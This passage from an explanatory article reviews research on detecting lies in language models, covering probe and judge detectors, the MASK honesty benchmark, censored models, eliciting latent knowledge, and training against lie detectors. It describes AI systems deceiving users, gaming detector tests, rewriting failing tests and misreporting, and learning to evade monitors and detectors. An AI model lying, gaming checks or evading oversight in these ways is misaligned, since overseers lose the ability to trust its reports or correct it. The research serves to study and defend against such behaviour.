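They then questioned each model about its own secret and about things it had no reason to hide, such as whether it knew the user's age. They ran the same four detectors they had tried on 31 models (2 billion to 1 trillion parameters) told to lie. The table shows median results for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning.

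| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | Accuracy index, told to lie | Accuracy index, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Apollo probe | 85% | 52% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On the trained models, two of the detectors did little or no better than chance. The Apollo probe's scores did contain some information, since a detector with an index of 0.75 always has some threshold that gives a balanced accuracy of at least 65%. But the researchers had set its threshold using ordinary, harmless requests. To find a better one, they would have needed confirmed lies from similar models, which are scarce.

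The detectors failed for different reasons. When the researchers gave an untrained Qwen the secret about gender as an instruction, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did no better than chance. These two methods apparently can't detect this kind of lie, whether it comes from training or an instruction. The probe on "did you lie?" scored 85% on the instructed model, so training probably caused its lower score on the trained model.

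### Why the best score is too good

The fourth detector, a judge model that read the transcripts and the reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 82% on the trained models. Part of that accuracy comes from how Cooney and colleagues chose the lies. They kept an answer only if the reasoning revealed the model's belief, which favored a judge that could read the reasoning.

Suppose a model tells 1,000 lies and its reasoning reveals the belief behind 600 of them. A judge catches 95% of those 600 but only 10% of the other 400, so it catches 610 lies, or 61%. If researchers discard the 400 before the test, they will report a sensitivity of 95%.

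Suppose a newer model reveals its belief in only 300 of 1,000 lies. The judge catches about 36% of the 1,000, but its reported sensitivity is still 95%, because the researchers again discard the lies it would have missed. A test built this way can't show that a model's reasoning has become harder to read.

OpenAI reported such a change in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease" from previous models in how well a monitor can use the chain of thought. OpenAI says models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them, so they are evidence that the model can do this, but not that it tends to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside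 ordinary-looking text, and says Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, anyone who repeated the Institute's experiment on Astra might be able to confirm fewer of its beliefs.

Smith and colleagues had raised a related objection to using a model's reasoning to label its answers. If researchers call an answer deceptive only when the model writes down its intention to deceive, they will label every deception without a written intention as honest. A program that only detects talk about deception could then get a perfect score.

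The value of the results depends on what people want from a detector. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several for auditing a model, from a strong hope, that they will justify confident claims about what a model believes. One such claim would be that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control.

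Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is hiding such a goal. The model denies it, and a detector classifies the denial as honest. If the detector has a balanced accuracy of 65%, split evenly between the two kinds of error, the auditor should lower the estimate only to 12%. With the judge's 82%, the estimate would fall to just over 5%, but 82% is a flattering measure of the judge's accuracy. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach but the weak one is plausible.

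Their test was also fairly easy, because they did not train any of the models to beat the detectors. They add that a capable model might notice when a lie detector is being tested and make its lies easy to catch until the test is over. They know of no study that has looked for this directly.

### Asking the same question without pressure

Researchers can also leave the model as it is and compare its answers in different situations. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested 30 widely used models on 1,500 scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a reason to state something false about a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. They also asked about the same fact three times in neutral conversations, and added two indirect questions if the answer was a simple yes or no. If the neutral answers disagreed, they recorded that the model had no belief. If the neutral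 answers agreed but the model contradicted them under pressure, they counted the contradiction as a lie.

Comparing a model's neutral answers with its answers under pressure separates honesty from accuracy. A model that gives the true poverty rate, 11.4%, when nothing is at stake but writes 4% in a politician's press release has lied. A test that only compared its neutral answers with the facts would still give it a perfect score.

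Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Grok 2 lied in 63% of the scenarios, GPT-4o in 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still in use, although it makes mistakes. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their automated system agreed with 86.4% of the labels.

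The method assumes that a model keeps its belief when the conversation changes, and that it takes the new conversation seriously. Smith and colleagues doubt both assumptions. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent who knows about a security breach, and the President asks him whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were safe, but it also wrote "I snap to attention" and described the agent's posture and expression. MASK would count the reply as a lie, although it reads like fiction.

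Smith and colleagues tested whether models find these scenarios realistic by showing several Google models the instructions from MASK and some real instructions written by software developers. Every model except Gemma rated most groups of MASK instructions much less likely than the developers' instructions to appear in real use. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written the MASK instructions, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Ren and colleagues had tried to avoid obviously fictional scenarios, so realism is evidently hard to achieve. The evidence isn't decisive, because asking a model whether a scenario is realistic may make it doubt the scenario's realism.

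A new conversation can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, and it kept saying so when questioned unless they gave it strong contrary evidence or used prompts designed to break its restrictions. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it did not hold on to the identity in the same way. Telling a model "You can stop roleplaying now" was also almost always enough to make it drop the characters in MASK. Smith and colleagues infer that Gemini may really have believed it was Qwen. If so, a researcher who knew that it was Gemini would wrongly label a sincere answer as a lie.

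It is harder to attribute beliefs to a language model than to an animal, because an animal's desires are easier to guess. If a hungry dog walks past a sausage, it probably hasn't noticed it. With a language model, researchers are unsure of both the beliefs and the desires, and many combinations of the two could explain the same behaviour. A model that only chats also takes no actions that could contradict its words. Smith and colleagues therefore see some promise in studying models that act. If a coding agent rewrites a failing test so that it passes and then reports that the code works, its actions are evidence about what it knew. But the agent may just be repeating a routine that earned rewards in training.

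### When the answer key is wrong

Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of prompted and trained lies, has some of the same problems. It reports that both probes and follow-up questions did little better than chance in many of its settings. According to Cooney and colleagues, it counts a model as lying if the model held a belief that contradicted its answer in any context, even if it might not have held that belief when it gave the answer.

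In one setting, as in Anthropic's harm-pressure test, a wrong multiple-choice answer counts as a lie if the model answers correctly when the user mentions no harmful plan. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the questions. It flagged 20% as having the wrong answer marked correct, 8% as ambiguous or having several correct answers, and 2% as having none. Manual spot checks found a similar error rate. In transcripts from Llama 3.3, the checking model disputed the marked answer for 34% of the supposed lies but only 13% of the honest answers.

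A wrong answer key doesn't necessarily make the label wrong, because a model can lie about something it mistakenly believes. But a model that changes its answer to a badly written question may just be guessing. If a third of the supposed lies were guesses, a perfect detector wouldn't flag them, and its measured sensitivity would be 67%. Cooney and colleagues don't know how much the errors affected published results. They found hardly any wrong labels in the version of this setting that Anthropic used for its own comparison.

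Smith and colleagues examined an earlier, cruder version of the setting. Gemma 3 often chose a wrong letter and then told the user it had done so deliberately to disrupt his plan. It was probably trying to refuse while following an instruction to reply with a single letter. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to explain itself, though a weak model might try to deceive him and fail.

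### Falsehoods that researchers did not plant

Some models say false things because of how their developers trained them for ordinary use. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* describes experiments on Chinese models that make false claims about politically sensitive subjects or refuse to discuss them. When asked about the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3 usually gives a false answer but occasionally a true one. The true answers indicate that it has the information.

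The researchers chose 90 questions that Qwen3 tended to get wrong. To get the right answers, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini each question 20 times, kept facts that appeared at least three times and had a Google model verify them. This produced more than 1,500 facts. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller of two Qwen models revealed 26% of them. After extra training on honest answers about unrelated subjects, it revealed 73%. The training examples contained none of the censored facts, so the model must already have known them.

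Detecting the false answers was surprisingly easy. The researchers showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. The censored model judged this nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini, which isn't censored in this way. Asking a model to confess was less reliable, and the smaller Qwen confessed more often after true answers than after false ones.

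These models are more realistic than ones that researchers have trained to lie, but the experiments don't establish what a model believes when it gives a false answer. It may recite an approved paragraph without using what it knows. The labels also depend on whether an answer matches the facts, so a program that recognises falsehoods would score as well as one that recognises lies. The researchers left out answers on which their measures of truthfulness disagreed, which probably made the task easier. They could build the answer key only because other companies' models discuss these subjects freely, but no other model can supply the facts about a model's private plans.

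### Saying what the overseer expects to hear

Researchers can label these answers because they can find out the truth. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider an AI system that knows something its overseers can't see. They imagine a model, the predictor, that forecasts what cameras and other sensors will show. Another program uses the forecasts to choose actions whose results will look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine whatever has happened. The predictor may "know" about the tampering, and the problem is how to extract that knowledge.

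One idea is to train a reporter, a program that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about it. Suppose the cameras are guarding a diamond. People watch videos of simple situations and label the diamond as safe or gone, and training rewards the reporter for giving the same answers. A reporter could do equally well by translating what the predictor knows or by working out what a person watching the video would believe and giving that as its answer.

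| What happens | What a person watching believes | Reporter that translates | Reporter that simulates the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and plays the camera an old recording | Safe | Gone | Safe |

If the training examples are all like the top two rows, we can't tell from the reporter's score which kind it is. Adding examples like the bottom row makes the problem worse, because people would label the diamond as safe and training would penalise a truthful reporter.

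The same thing could happen with a chatbot. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives the example of asking a language model whether it is now completely honest. A model that says whatever the questioner is most likely to believe will answer yes. If the parliamentary committee trained a verifier on its opinions of past witnesses, the verifier might only predict what the committee will think of the minister.

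The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state. A reporter that only simulates a person needs nothing but the video, yet it could earn this reward without being any more truthful. It could vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories that a person would find consistent with the video.

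This worst-case argument shows that a good score can't rule out the simulator, not that training would produce it. The translator might also be harder to learn, since it has to convert the AI system's picture of the world into human terms. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, names this conversion as the core difficulty.

Later researchers have looked for the truth in a model's activations. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) describes a search for patterns that indicate the truth even when the model's answer is false. A probe that finds the right pattern may avoid the problem of false answers. But a probe trained on labels from people could instead find a pattern for what people believe, and the two patterns would give the same results on every question that people can answer correctly.

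### Training a model with its lie detector

A developer with a lie detector will be tempted to use it in training, by rewarding the model less for answers the detector flags. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that such training can make a model honest, but can also teach it to lie without being caught.

The researchers avoided having to determine what the model believes by putting the relevant facts in the prompt. In one example, an app's records show that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. An answer counts as deceptive if it contradicts the records. The simulated raters tended to prefer a deceptive answer unless the detector flagged it.

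The table shows three of the results. Some models learned by trying out their own answers, and others learned from a fixed set of answers.

| How the model learned | Lies the detector caught during training | Lies among the model's answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Trying out its own answers | 95% | 8% |
| Trying out its own answers | 57% | 93% |
| From a fixed set of answers | 82% | 15% |

Among models that tried out their own answers, the rate of deception changed sharply when the detector caught about 70% to 75% of lies. Below that range, more than 85% of their answers were deceptive, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of them. Models that learned from fixed answers were deceptive less than 25% of the time with any realistic detector, perhaps because they had less opportunity to discover what it missed.

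The outcome also depended on how strongly training constrained the model to stay close to its original behaviour, which was mostly honest. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, the model stayed honest under a strong constraint, but under a very weak one, about 90% of its answers were deceptive and undetected.

These experiments used one set of scenarios and Llama models with at most 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so the exact turning point will probably differ for other scenarios and models. Cundy and Gleave expect detectors to work better on larger models, but also expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn to evade them.

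Many of the evasive models' lies scored just low enough to pass the detector but still higher than true answers. A stricter threshold would have caught more of them, but also raised more false alarms. That detector would flag almost no lies, though, so a developer would have little reason to suspect a problem and tighten the threshold. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training and using it to check whether the model has adapted to the detector used in training.
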